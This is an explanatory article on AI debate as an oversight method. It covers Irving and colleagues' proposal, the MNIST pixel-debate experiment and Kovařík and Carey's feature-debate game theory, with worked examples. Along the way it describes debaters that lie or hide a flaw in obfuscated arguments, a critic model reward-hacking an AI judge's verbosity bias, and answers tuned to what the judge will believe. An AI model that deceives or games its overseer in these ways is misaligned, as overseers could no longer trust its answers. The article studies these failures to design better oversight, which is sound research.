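# AI debate before a judge with limited capacity: the rules, the zero-sum score and the judge's Bayesian updating

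## What AI debate is and what is needed to model it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems answer a question and argue about their answers before a judge, usually a person, whose verdict decides which system earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Economists had already studied a very similar situation. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, analysed two informed parties who argue before an uninformed listener, and asked what rules would help the listener reach the right conclusion.

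### Rewarding answers that people cannot check

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. When they can't, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Ratings can be unreliable for other reasons too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had just stated between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This problem is different from a lack of expertise, and it isn't obvious that listening to a debate would fix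 it.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example where the judge's expertise is the limit. They imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge.

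Irving and colleagues arrange such tasks on a ladder. Some tasks people can demonstrate themselves. Others they can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Further up, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, so a second AI system should point it out. But the alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the reply may have flaws of its own. Debate is what this sequence turns into if nobody cuts it off early. The 2018 proposal has five steps:

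1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

After training, a user needs only the first two steps: the system answers, and nobody has to hold the debate.

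Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can't think of a statement that could still change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what could be said about beaches and weather. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players and learn something about who played better.

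The proposal's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim holds, they also hope that the debaters' best play is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that ordinary training methods can find that best play, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, concedes that people might be poor judges, even of the simplest facts in dispute, and that training is not guaranteed to reach best play.

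The central claim has a known weakness, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can split a question into many sub-questions and answer all but one correctly, in such a way that neither side can feasibly work out which answer is wrong. The honest opponent may then know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show where the error is. Li and colleagues use an example to show that lies are fairly easy to refute in a robust argument but can be hard to find in a brittle one, where a single error could overturn the conclusion. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is in fact false, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has better than a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, she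 may have misreported only one, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore propose a rule under which Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument depends on such a small margin.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of the theory assumes debaters already know how the judge will rule. Even when the honest side has a winning strategy, training may never find it. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

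### A used car with three parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turns the question of when the true answer wins a debate into a mathematical one. It assumes that debaters know exactly how the judge will react, so it covers the outcome of optimal play but not whether training produces such play. Even with this assumption, a model of debate needs probability theory to represent what the judge doesn't know and game theory to work out how the debaters will respond to it.

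A model of debate must also give the debaters an advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues had the debaters know more than the judge rather than think better. For example, the debaters see a whole handwritten digit while the judge sees only a few of its pixels. This leaves out any advantage in reasoning, since the judge could answer perfectly if shown everything. Lechner and colleagues give some reason to think this omission is tolerable. They think AI's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computation than in having learned things about the world that people haven't.

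A buyer looking at a used car wants to know whether at least two of three parts (the brakes, the engine and the gearbox) are sound. The buyer is the judge. The debaters, Alice and Bob, know the condition of all three parts. Alice shows the buyer one inspection result, then Bob shows another, and the buyer has no time to see the third. The debaters choose which results to show but can't fake them. In this car the brakes and the engine are sound and the gearbox is worn, so the true answer is yes, written as 1 (no would be 0).

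Each part's condition is a *feature*, an elementary fact that a debater can reveal, and a full list of the three conditions is a *world*. Eight worlds are possible. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the judge assigns to them before anyone speaks. Suppose the buyer thinks that brakes on such cars are sound 80% of the time, and engines and gearboxes half the time, all independently. Each of the four worlds with sound brakes then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and each of the four with bad brakes has 0.05. The answer is yes in three of the worlds with sound brakes and one of those with bad brakes, so the buyer initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65.

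Alice now shows that the engine is sound. *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Here H is "at least two parts are sound" and E is "the engine is sound". P(H) is 0.65 and P(E) is 0.5. The worlds where both H and E are true have a total probability of 0.45, so P(E given H) is 0.45/0.65, and the rule gives P(H given E) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the formula a mathematical triviality, and it does just cross out the worlds that the evidence excludes and rescale the rest. The formula is useful because P(E given H) is often easier to find than P(H given E).

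Then Bob shows the worn gearbox. Two worlds remain possible, one with sound brakes (prior probability 0.2) and one with bad brakes (0.05). Dividing each prior probability by their sum, 0.25, gives updated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The *posterior mean* is the average of the quantity in question, weighted by these updated probabilities. The quantity is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, so the posterior mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

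For a yes-or-no question, the posterior mean is the probability of yes, but the definition also covers questions of degree. If the buyer had asked what fraction of the parts are sound, the answer would be 2/3 in one of the two remaining worlds (probability 0.8) and 1/3 in the other (probability 0.2). The posterior mean would be 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, which is not the correct fraction in any possible world.

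### What the debaters should show

Alice argues for yes, so let her payoff be the judge's final estimate. Bob argues for no, and his payoff is the negative of that estimate. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, so this is a *zero-sum game*. Kovařík and Carey model the judge as part of the rules rather than as a player, with a fixed way of turning revealed facts into payoffs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a *strategy* as a plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. Alice's strategy is a choice of opening. Bob's strategy must include a reply to each opening, even the ones Alice won't use. Bob sees what Alice has shown before he chooses, so the game has perfect information and we can solve it by reasoning backwards. We first find Bob's best reply to each opening, then find Alice's best opening given those replies.

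| Alice shows | Estimate after each possible reply | Bob's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| brakes sound | engine: 1; gearbox: 0.5 | gearbox | 0.5 |
| engine sound | brakes: 1; gearbox: 0.8 | gearbox | 0.8 |
| gearbox worn | brakes: 0.5; engine: 0.8 | brakes | 0.5 |

Alice should show the engine. The buyer already tends to trust the brakes, so she uses her one move to show the fact that the buyer would not have assumed. For each opening i, Bob can choose the reply j that makes the estimate after i and j as low as possible, and Alice picks the i for which this lowest estimate is highest. Game theorists call this max-min play. The resulting payoff to Alice, 0.8, is the *value of the game*. She can secure at least that much however Bob plays, and Bob can stop her from getting more.

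The pair of strategies is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If Alice opens with anything else, Bob's replies bring the estimate down to 0.5. If Bob answers the engine with the brakes, the estimate goes up to 1. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoffs, which is why we can speak of *the* value. It doesn't matter who starts in this example, although it can for other questions. If Bob started, he would open with the gearbox, Alice would answer with the engine, and the buyer would again end at 0.8.

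Bob chose to show the gearbox, but the buyer's calculation treats both results as if they had turned up by chance. If the brakes had been bad, Bob would have done better to show them, because a sound engine and bad brakes leave the estimate at 0.5. A buyer who noticed this would conclude that the brakes are fine and that the answer is yes. A *literal judge*, such as Kovařík and Carey's, updates on the facts alone, while a *strategic judge* also considers why the debaters chose them.

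### The estimate, the answers and the outcome

A debate produces three numbers that are easy to confuse. The judge's estimate is what the judge believes at the end, which is 0.8 for the buyer. The debaters' answers are what each of them committed to before showing anything. The outcome is the winning answer, which is the one the buyer leaves with.

Suppose the answer closer to the buyer's estimate wins, which is roughly how Kovařík and Carey score debates. If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0.3, Alice is 0.2 away from the estimate of 0.8 and Bob is 0.5 away. The outcome is 1, which is correct. If Bob answers 0.7 instead, the debaters show the same two facts and the buyer again believes 0.8, but Bob is only 0.1 away and wins. The outcome is now 0.7, and the *debate error*, the distance between the winning answer and the truth, rises from 0 to 0.3. Bob won by moving his answer towards what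 the buyer was going to believe. Both debaters can plan like this because the exchange of facts that follows any pair of answers is a game with a value, which they can work out before they commit to their answers.

Some versions of debate lack one or more of the three numbers. In the 2018 proposal, the judge names a winner and need not state a probability. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend instead of letting the debaters choose, and took the judge's closing probabilities as the decision. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge considers one proposed answer and a critic's case, and the verdict becomes a reward label for the model that produced the answer.

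### A cap or a price

The buyer could look at only two results. The simplest way to model a judge with limited capacity is to cap the number of facts the judge sees. In Kovařík and Carey's version, each debater reveals N features, so the judge has to process 2N. The used car example is the case N = 1.

Glazer and Rubinstein also use a cap. Their listener wants to know which side the majority of five yes-or-no aspects supports, but can hear only two arguments. They found the case of three aspects uninteresting, for a reason that also applies to the car. The buyer could announce beforehand that Alice wins if she shows two sound parts and loses otherwise. She can do that exactly when the true answer is yes, so the buyer would never be wrong and wouldn't need Bob. But the buyer would then be following a fixed rule instead of estimating anything.

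Caps also have a practical use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in training with an AI judge. In preliminary experiments, the critic soon dominated when its turn had no limit. It produced long-winded text that exploited the judge's bias towards verbosity.

The alternative is to penalize the judge for each further round and let the judge decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues did this with human judges who had to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every time the judge chose to continue. A round that raises this probability from 70% to about 72.5% just offsets the penalty. Without a penalty, the debaters could in principle have kept quoting until the judge had seen the entire story. The penalty didn't apply to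 the debaters, because if it had, a debater who expected to lose could have saved points by making a worse argument and losing sooner.

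## Revealing pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but language models were too weak for that in 2018, so they ran a small experiment with images from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, white on black. The judge decides which digit an image shows from four or six pixels that the debaters choose to reveal. Kovařík and Carey took this game as the starting point for their model, with images as the worlds and pixels as the features.

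### The rules and the judge

The honest debater names the true digit, and the liar names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel each, so N is 2 in the four-pixel game and 3 in the six-pixel game. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, which belong to the pen stroke rather than the black background. A debater can choose misleading pixels but can't misreport them. Irving and colleagues consider this essential because debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin.

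In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image is a 5, but Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which 5s and 6s share. Bob claims it is a 5 and reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. After seeing six pixels, the judge correctly settles on 5.

The judge is a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. Before any debates, Irving and colleagues trained it on images that showed only four or six nonzero pixels, chosen at random. The network takes in two grids, one marking which pixels are visible and one giving their brightness. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. Blind guessing would give 10%. Irving and colleagues then kept the network fixed during the debates. Training it further would have required the correct answers, which debate is meant to work without.

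For each digit the network outputs a number called a *logit*. Logits translate into probabilities, and for any two digits a and b,

P(a) / P(b) = e^(logit of a − logit of b)

The debater whose digit has the higher logit, and is therefore more probable, wins. The other eight digits don't count, so if the debaters claim 5 and 6, the contest is between those two even if the network gives its highest logit to 3. Training of this kind pushes the network's probabilities towards the ones that Bayes' rule would give for pixels drawn at random. The network is a literal judge because it applies the same probabilities to pixels that two opponents have picked.

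The debaters involve no training at all. For every move, a program ran *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that samples possible continuations of a game instead of working through all of them. It made 10,000 *rollouts* per move. Each rollout followed one sequence of pixels to the end of the debate and put the result to the judge. The search returns more often to moves that have turned out well, but it also gives each move a bonus for having had few tries:

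bonus = P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

Here P is 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. After the last rollout, the debater plays the move with the most tries. A typical MNIST digit has around 150 nonzero pixels, which allows roughly 10 trillion ordered ways of revealing six, so the search for the early moves samples only a tiny fraction of them. But the program could run the actual judge on the actual image as often as it needed to. These debaters therefore have nearly exact information about how the judge will react, which a trained debater would have to predict.

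### Fixing the claim in advance

Irving and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. With *precommitment*, the liar names a digit at the start and has to stick to it. In the other version, the liar doesn't name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest logit of all ten, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The table gives the share of debates that the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest wins, claim not fixed | Honest wins, claim fixed |
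|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually cite the rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happens because an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the true digit than for a false one. The honest debater chooses half the pixels, looking for evidence of the true digit, and this more than makes up for the half that the liar chooses.

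Much of the rise, however, comes from fixing the claim. With six pixels, replacing random pixels with a debate without a fixed claim adds 15.0 percentage points, and fixing the claim adds another 14.5. With four pixels, the same two changes add 11.5 and 25.5 points. In a four-pixel debate against a liar who isn't tied to a digit, an honest debater who has to move first wins 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

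Suppose the image is a 4 and the liar opens with a pixel on the long vertical stroke, which would also fit a 1, a 7 or a 9. If the honest debater answers with a pixel that fits a 4 much better than a 1, the liar can work towards a 9. If the honest debater guards against the 9 first, the liar can go for the 1. A liar without a fixed claim only needs some wrong digit to end up ahead of the true one, and which digit that is can depend on how the honest debater plays. A liar with a fixed claim needs the same wrong digit to come out ahead however the honest debater plays. Any plan that works with a fixed claim also works without one, so with perfect play fixing the claim can never help the liar. It also lets the honest debater spend every pixel on telling the true digit apart from a single rival. The same rule kept Alice from switching to Hawaii in the vacation debate.

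The liar with a fixed claim can still pick the best lie for each image. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. Because the search is partly random, a lie that ought to lose will sometimes win by luck, and trying nine lies makes this more likely. They therefore played each lie three times and averaged the results before picking the best one. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate drops slightly, to 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

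### The advantage of moving second

In every version, the honest debater does better when the liar starts. This second-mover advantage is the difference between the two rows. Without a fixed claim, it is 68.4 − 51.0 = 17.4 points with four pixels and 81.5 − 67.4 = 14.1 points with six. With a fixed claim, it shrinks to 2.9 points with four pixels and 3.0 with six. The liar gains exactly as much from moving second.

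Irving and colleagues explain the advantage with a *strategy-stealing* argument, a type of proof from game theory in which one player copies a plan that would have worked for the other. A debater with a plan that wins when moving first can also use it when moving second, by responding to the opponent's pixels one move late. The debater initially ignores the opponent's first pixel and plays the plan's opening. After the opponent reveals a second pixel, the debater treats the opponent's first pixel as the reply to that opening and plays the plan's next move. This continues to the end, when the opponent's last pixel is treated as the reply to the debater's last one.

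The revealed pixels are then a set that the debater could have produced by moving first and following the plan. The network sees only which pixels are visible and how bright they are, not their order or who chose them, so it must give the same verdict, and the debater wins. If the opponent reveals the pixel that the plan calls for, the debater reveals any other pixel and counts it as the opponent's reply. This is safe because the plan beats every reply.

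With perfect play, then, a debater who wins an image when moving first also wins it when moving second. The gap between the rows would be the share of images on which the order alone decides the winner. That share would be about one in six for four pixels and a liar with no fixed claim, and about one in thirty once the claim is fixed. The measured gaps probably also reflect the limits of the search. Whoever reveals the last pixel has about 150 options and can test each many times, but the opening move depends on guesses about trillions of continuations.

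The argument holds only if the judge ignores the order of the evidence. Kovařík and Carey prove a corresponding result for their model, but note that in real debates first impressions may favour whoever speaks first.

### Lies that end in an 8 or a 9

When the judge gets six random pixels, its mistakes show no obvious pattern across the digits. In debates, the liar's wins cluster on false claims of 8 and 9. The easiest lies to get past the judge are that a 5 is an 8 and that a 4 is a 9.

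Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule about nonzero pixels is responsible. Adding a stroke or two to a 5 turns it into an 8, and closing the top of an open 4 turns it into something like a 9. Almost every white pixel in the 5 could therefore also belong to an 8. The black gap where the extra stroke would be shows that the digit is not an 8, but the honest debater isn't allowed to reveal black pixels. The reverse lie is easier to refute. If the image is an 8 and the liar claims 5, the honest debater can reveal white pixels at the lower left, where a 5 usually has none.

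A strategic judge could get around the rule by noticing that the debater who claims an 8 never showed a pixel from the lower left, and inferring that the digit may not be an 8. The network can't make this inference because it was trained on randomly chosen pixels, so a pixel's absence told it nothing about the debater's motives. The cluster on 8 and 9 therefore results from the permitted evidence and how the judge reads it, and tells us little about whether lies in general are hard to refute.

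### Assigned roles and a small classifier

Irving and colleagues told one debater to lie, whereas their proposal lets both debaters choose their answers. The experiment is still informative, because if the true digit beats all nine lies, a debater who was free to choose would have no reason to name a different digit. On the remaining images, at least one lie beats the truth, but another lie may beat that one, so the win rates don't show which digit two free debaters would name.

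The 2018 experiment also compared debate only with random pixels, so it did not show whether the second debater was needed. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) compares debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser picks all the evidence. It divides each image into 36 cells, shows the judge four of them, and calculates the best play exactly. No player has to be honest. The adviser and the first debater each name whichever digit they can make score highest, while the second debater names no digit and only tries to lower the first debater's score.

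On MNIST, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with four random cells. The lone adviser named the true digit on 90.4% of images and the first debater on about 95.3%, so most of the improvement over random evidence appeared without an opponent. Averaging the judge's probabilities over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, with no selection, gave 93.5%. The opponent mattered far more on a version of MNIST without its simplest statistical cues. There the adviser's accuracy fell to 72.0% because it found combinations of cells that misled the judge, while the first debater stayed at about 93%. Averaging did slightly better than the first debater, at 94.7%. When judges learned from the evidence that players chose, no form of debate clearly beat the adviser on any of the datasets. For this kind of task, an opponent seems mainly to protect a judge whose training didn't prepare it for selected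 evidence.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) removed the assigned lie in a different way, by having each debater defend only the answer it gave by itself. A debate therefore takes place only when two models disagree. The debaters are AI models that can process both images and text, while the judge is a language model that can't see the image. On the disputed questions, the strongest of the four models was right 55.0% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 59.9% and debate to 60.5%. The weakest model's accuracy rose much further, from 30.7% to 46.5% with consultancy and 59.3% with debate, but much of that gain is expected because the judge can side with a better opponent. Unlike the judge in the MNIST game, this judge receives no pixels guaranteed to be accurate, only the debaters' descriptions and arguments.

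The other limitation of the 2018 experiment is that its judge was a tutorial-sized classifier. It can't follow an argument, and its errors may not resemble a person's. Irving and colleagues called the experiment "quite preliminary" and wrote that the judges should eventually be people, or models trained on people's judgments. They also built a website where people could play both debaters and the judge. In that version, the hidden image shows a cat or a dog, the debaters may say anything, true or false, and each can reveal one real pixel per debate.

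In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice honestly says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie that fits everything said so far. Each debater can reveal one pixel. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. Irving and colleagues played this informally at OpenAI and found that the honest side tended to win, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent details. They left a formal experiment for later.

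## Feature debate: the rules, the score and best play

In the pixel game, one debater had to defend a wrong digit. Kovařík and Carey drop that requirement and let both debaters choose any answer. Their model predicts which answers the debaters will choose and how far from the truth those answers can be.

In a *debate game*, two debaters who know the state of the world see a question, choose answers, argue in turn and receive payoffs that add up to zero. The outcome is the answer given by the debater with the higher payoff. A *feature debate* is a debate game in which each argument reveals one feature of the world and nothing else.

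For the general form of debate, Kovařík and Carey separate what a designer must accept from what a designer can choose. The designer must accept the possible worlds and their probabilities, how wrong each answer would be in each world, and which checks the judge can make. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the wrongness of an answer could be how dissatisfied the diner would be there, and a check could be a comparison of two menus. The designer can choose the question, the permitted answers, the language of the debate, what the debaters may say at each point, when they stop, and how their payoffs depend on the exchange. Software can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence, but others need a judge, such as a ban on restating a point in new words.

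*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems, although only one of them answers the question and the other disputes the answer.

### The rules

A feature debate runs as follows.

1. The prior determines how likely each world is, and one world, w, is the actual one. A world is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. Both debaters see the whole list.
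2. The question asks for the value of a function f, which turns every world into a number from 0 to 1. The true answer is f(w).
3. The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. Each is a number from 0 to 1.
4. A random draw decides who speaks first.
5. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each. Neither may repeat a feature, and they stop when each has revealed N.
6. The judge updates the prior on these 2N features and computes the posterior mean of f, written m.
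7. Player 1 receives |m − a₂| − |m − a₁|. Player 2 receives the negative of that.

The restriction to numbers between 0 and 1 still allows many kinds of question. A yes-or-no question uses only 0 and 1, and questions about how likely something is, or to what degree it holds, use the values between them. A measurement such as the distance to the Moon can be rescaled to fit. A question with several components can be split into one debate per component.

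Because the list of features is endless, a debater who would rather not help the judge can always reveal something irrelevant.

Debaters in this model never misreport a feature. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because lying wouldn't help a debater: the opponent could point to the lie, and the judge could test it and penalise the liar. The judge can verify only one feature per debate, but that is enough, because testing any one lie would expose a debater who had told several. The argument assumes that the opponent can still object after the last reveal, when neither debater has a turn left, and that the penalty outweighs the gain from lying.

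A zero-sum debate may be worthless if nobody tests what the debaters say. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a debate in which debaters can send any message without penalty and nobody verifies it. Each debater then presents whatever favours its own side, so the messages carry no information about the right answer, and even an ideal judge does no better than one who ignores the debate. Economists call this outcome "babbling" in models of "cheap talk".

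The judge in feature debate is literal, starts from the correct prior and makes no arithmetic mistakes, so the debaters can work out m from the set of revealed features alone. A strategic judge needs a different model, such as the one in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), where the judge publicly commits to a rule for picking the winner before the debate starts.

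### What the score rewards

In the example of the used car with sound brakes, a sound engine and a worn gearbox, best play left the buyer with an estimate of 0.8. If Alice is player 1 and answers 1 while Bob answers 0.3, she receives |0.8 − 0.3| − |0.8 − 1| = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and he receives −0.3.

Suppose in general that Alice's answer is higher than Bob's. If m is at or below Bob's answer, she loses the full distance between the two answers. Her payoff rises steadily as m moves from his answer to hers, and she gains the full distance if m is at or above her answer. Since her payoff never falls as m rises, she can do no better than to push m as high as possible, and Bob can do no better than to push it as low as possible. Their answers affect the exchange of facts only by determining who tries to raise m and who tries to lower it.

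Other scores would break this pattern. Kovařík and Carey mention one that divides a fixed reward in proportion to 1 over the distance between each debater's answer and the judge's estimate m. If the answers are 0.4 and 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 gives the debater with the higher answer the whole reward. An estimate of 0.8 gives that debater only two thirds, because the distances are then 0.4 and 0.2. That debater would therefore have a reason to hold back good evidence once the judge's estimate had reached 0.6.

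### How far each debater can push

Let L be the estimate that results from best play when the debater pushing up speaks first, and M the estimate when the debater pushing down speaks first. For N = 1, write m(i, j) for the estimate after features i and j. Then

L = max over i of min over j of m(i, j)

M = min over i of max over j of m(i, j)

In longer debates, the max and min keep alternating until all 2N features have been revealed. Speaking second is never a disadvantage, by the same strategy-stealing argument as in the pixel game, so L is never larger than M.

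In the example of the car with three parts, L and M are both 0.8. They differ when the meaning of one fact depends heavily on another. Suppose a buyer asks how likely a different car is to run for five more years, and starts at 0.5. Three facts about this car matter: its mileage is low, its last owner paid a large repair bill, and its engine is new. Low mileage alone would raise the estimate to 0.7, the bill alone would lower it to 0.3, and the new engine alone would leave it at 0.5. Low mileage and a large bill together suggest that the car broke down early, which gives 0.3. Low mileage and a new engine suggest the same thing and also give 0.3. But the bill and the new engine together suggest that the money went on replacing the worst part, which gives 0.7.

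| First fact revealed | Lowest estimate the second speaker can reach | Highest estimate the second speaker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| low mileage | 0.3, with the repair bill | 0.7, with something irrelevant |
| repair bill | 0.3, with something irrelevant | 0.7, with the new engine |
| new engine | 0.3, with the low mileage | 0.7, with the repair bill |
| something irrelevant | 0.3, with the repair bill | 0.7, with the low mileage |

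The second speaker can reverse the effect of whatever the first speaker reveals. The estimate ends at 0.3 if the debater pushing it up speaks first, and at 0.7 if the debater pushing it down does. So L is 0.3 and M is 0.7.

### The optimal interval

The debaters choose their answers before they know who will speak first. To find the best answers, take Alice's average payoff over the two orders. If her answer is the higher one, m ends at L when she starts and at M when Bob starts. If hers is the lower one, it is the other way round. Other best play may stop pushing once more pushing no longer pays, but it gives the same payoffs, so in either case L and M each count for half:

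½(|L − a₂| − |L − a₁|) + ½(|M − a₂| − |M − a₁|)

Sorting the terms by answer gives

½(|L − a₂| + |M − a₂|) − ½(|L − a₁| + |M − a₁|)

Each bracket adds up the distances from one answer to the two ends of the interval from L to M. For any answer a inside the interval, |L − a| + |M − a| is simply its length, M − L. An answer that lies a distance d outside is d away from the nearer end and d + (M − L) away from the other, so its sum is (M − L) + 2d. Write dist(a, [L, M]) for this d, and let it be 0 for answers inside. The lengths cancel and so do the factors of ½ and 2:

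Alice's average payoff = dist(a₂, [L, M]) − dist(a₁, [L, M])

Alice controls only the second term. Whatever Bob answers, this term is zero if her answer is in [L, M], and otherwise it lowers her payoff by exactly the distance from her answer to the interval. The same reasoning holds for Bob, so the optimal answers are exactly those in [L, M], the *optimal interval*. Kovařík and Carey's printed proof mistakenly gives half this payoff, but this doesn't change the set of optimal answers.

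For the second car, L = 0.3 and M = 0.7. Alice answers 0.5 and Bob answers 0.9, so Bob pushes the estimate up. If he starts, the estimate ends at 0.3 and Alice receives |0.3 − 0.9| − |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If Alice starts, the estimate ends at 0.7 and she receives |0.7 − 0.9| − |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Her average is 0.2, which is how far Bob's answer lies outside the interval.

For the car with three parts, the interval is the single point 0.8. The true answer is 1, so an honest debater loses 0.2 on average to one who answers 0.8. The best play in this model is to answer what the judge will believe.

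### If everyone knows who speaks first

The random draw affects best play as well as fairness. Suppose Bob always speaks second and both debaters know it. He can toss a coin to answer either L or M. If he answers M and Alice's answer is lower, he pushes up and speaks last, so the estimate ends at M, his own answer, and he gains M − a₁. If he answers L, he gains a₁ − L in the same way. The average of the two gains is (M − L)/2 wherever in the interval Alice's answer lies, and she would only lose more by leaving the interval. She can hold him to that amount by answering the midpoint. In the second car, the second speaker gains 0.2.

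Bob's answer always wins when the order is fixed, so the user gets 0.3 or 0.7 even if the truth is 0.5. With a random order, two debaters who both answer 0.5 are playing optimally.

Irving and colleagues had already noticed that speaking order could give one side an advantage, and they suggested several remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, though this might make training noisier. They could hold two debates with the roles swapped. Or the disadvantaged side could receive a fixed number of points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points.

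The last two remedies differ in feature debate. Two debates with swapped roles, each scored separately, give Alice exactly twice the average payoff above, so the optimal interval stays the same, though the judge has twice as much to absorb. A fixed bonus of (M − L)/2 for the first speaker would make the payoffs even, but it wouldn't change anybody's best answer, so Bob would still toss a coin between L and M.

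### Scoring only wins and losses

The 2018 proposal rewards debaters only for winning. Irving and colleagues worry that this encourages gambling. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of a win. A debater who is behind might lie for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other its negative. Kovařík and Carey's score is graded in this way.

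When debaters can predict the judge perfectly, as they can here, the optimal interval is the same under both kinds of scoring. If the answer closer to m wins everything, the higher answer wins when m lies above the midpoint between the two answers.

An answer a inside [L, M] never does worse than break even. If the opponent gives a higher answer b, the midpoint lies above L. The debater who answered b pushes up but, when speaking first, gets no further than L, so b loses under that order. At best, b wins under the other order and breaks even. The same argument in reverse covers answers below a. An answer above M can do worse than break even. If the opponent answers M, the midpoint lies above M, and the higher answer loses under both orders. Likewise, an answer below L loses to L under both orders.

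Graded scoring penalizes answers outside the interval more strictly than win-or-lose scoring does. Suppose Alice answers 0.5 and Bob answers 0.85 for the second car. The midpoint of their answers is 0.675, so under win-or-lose scoring Bob wins when he speaks second and breaks even across the two speaking orders. Under graded scoring, he would lose 0.15 on average. To beat him under win-or-lose scoring, Alice has to choose her answer more carefully. If she answers 0.7, she wins in both orders.

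### Debate error and truth-promotion

The debate error is |f(w) − outcome|, where f(w) is the true answer. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* in the worst case if best play gives zero error in every world with nonzero prior probability. They also define a tolerant version, in which the error never exceeds some number ε, and an average version, in which the expected error over all worlds is at most ε. Every optimal way of playing must meet the standard, so a debate fails if some wrong answer is optimal, even if honest answers are optimal too.

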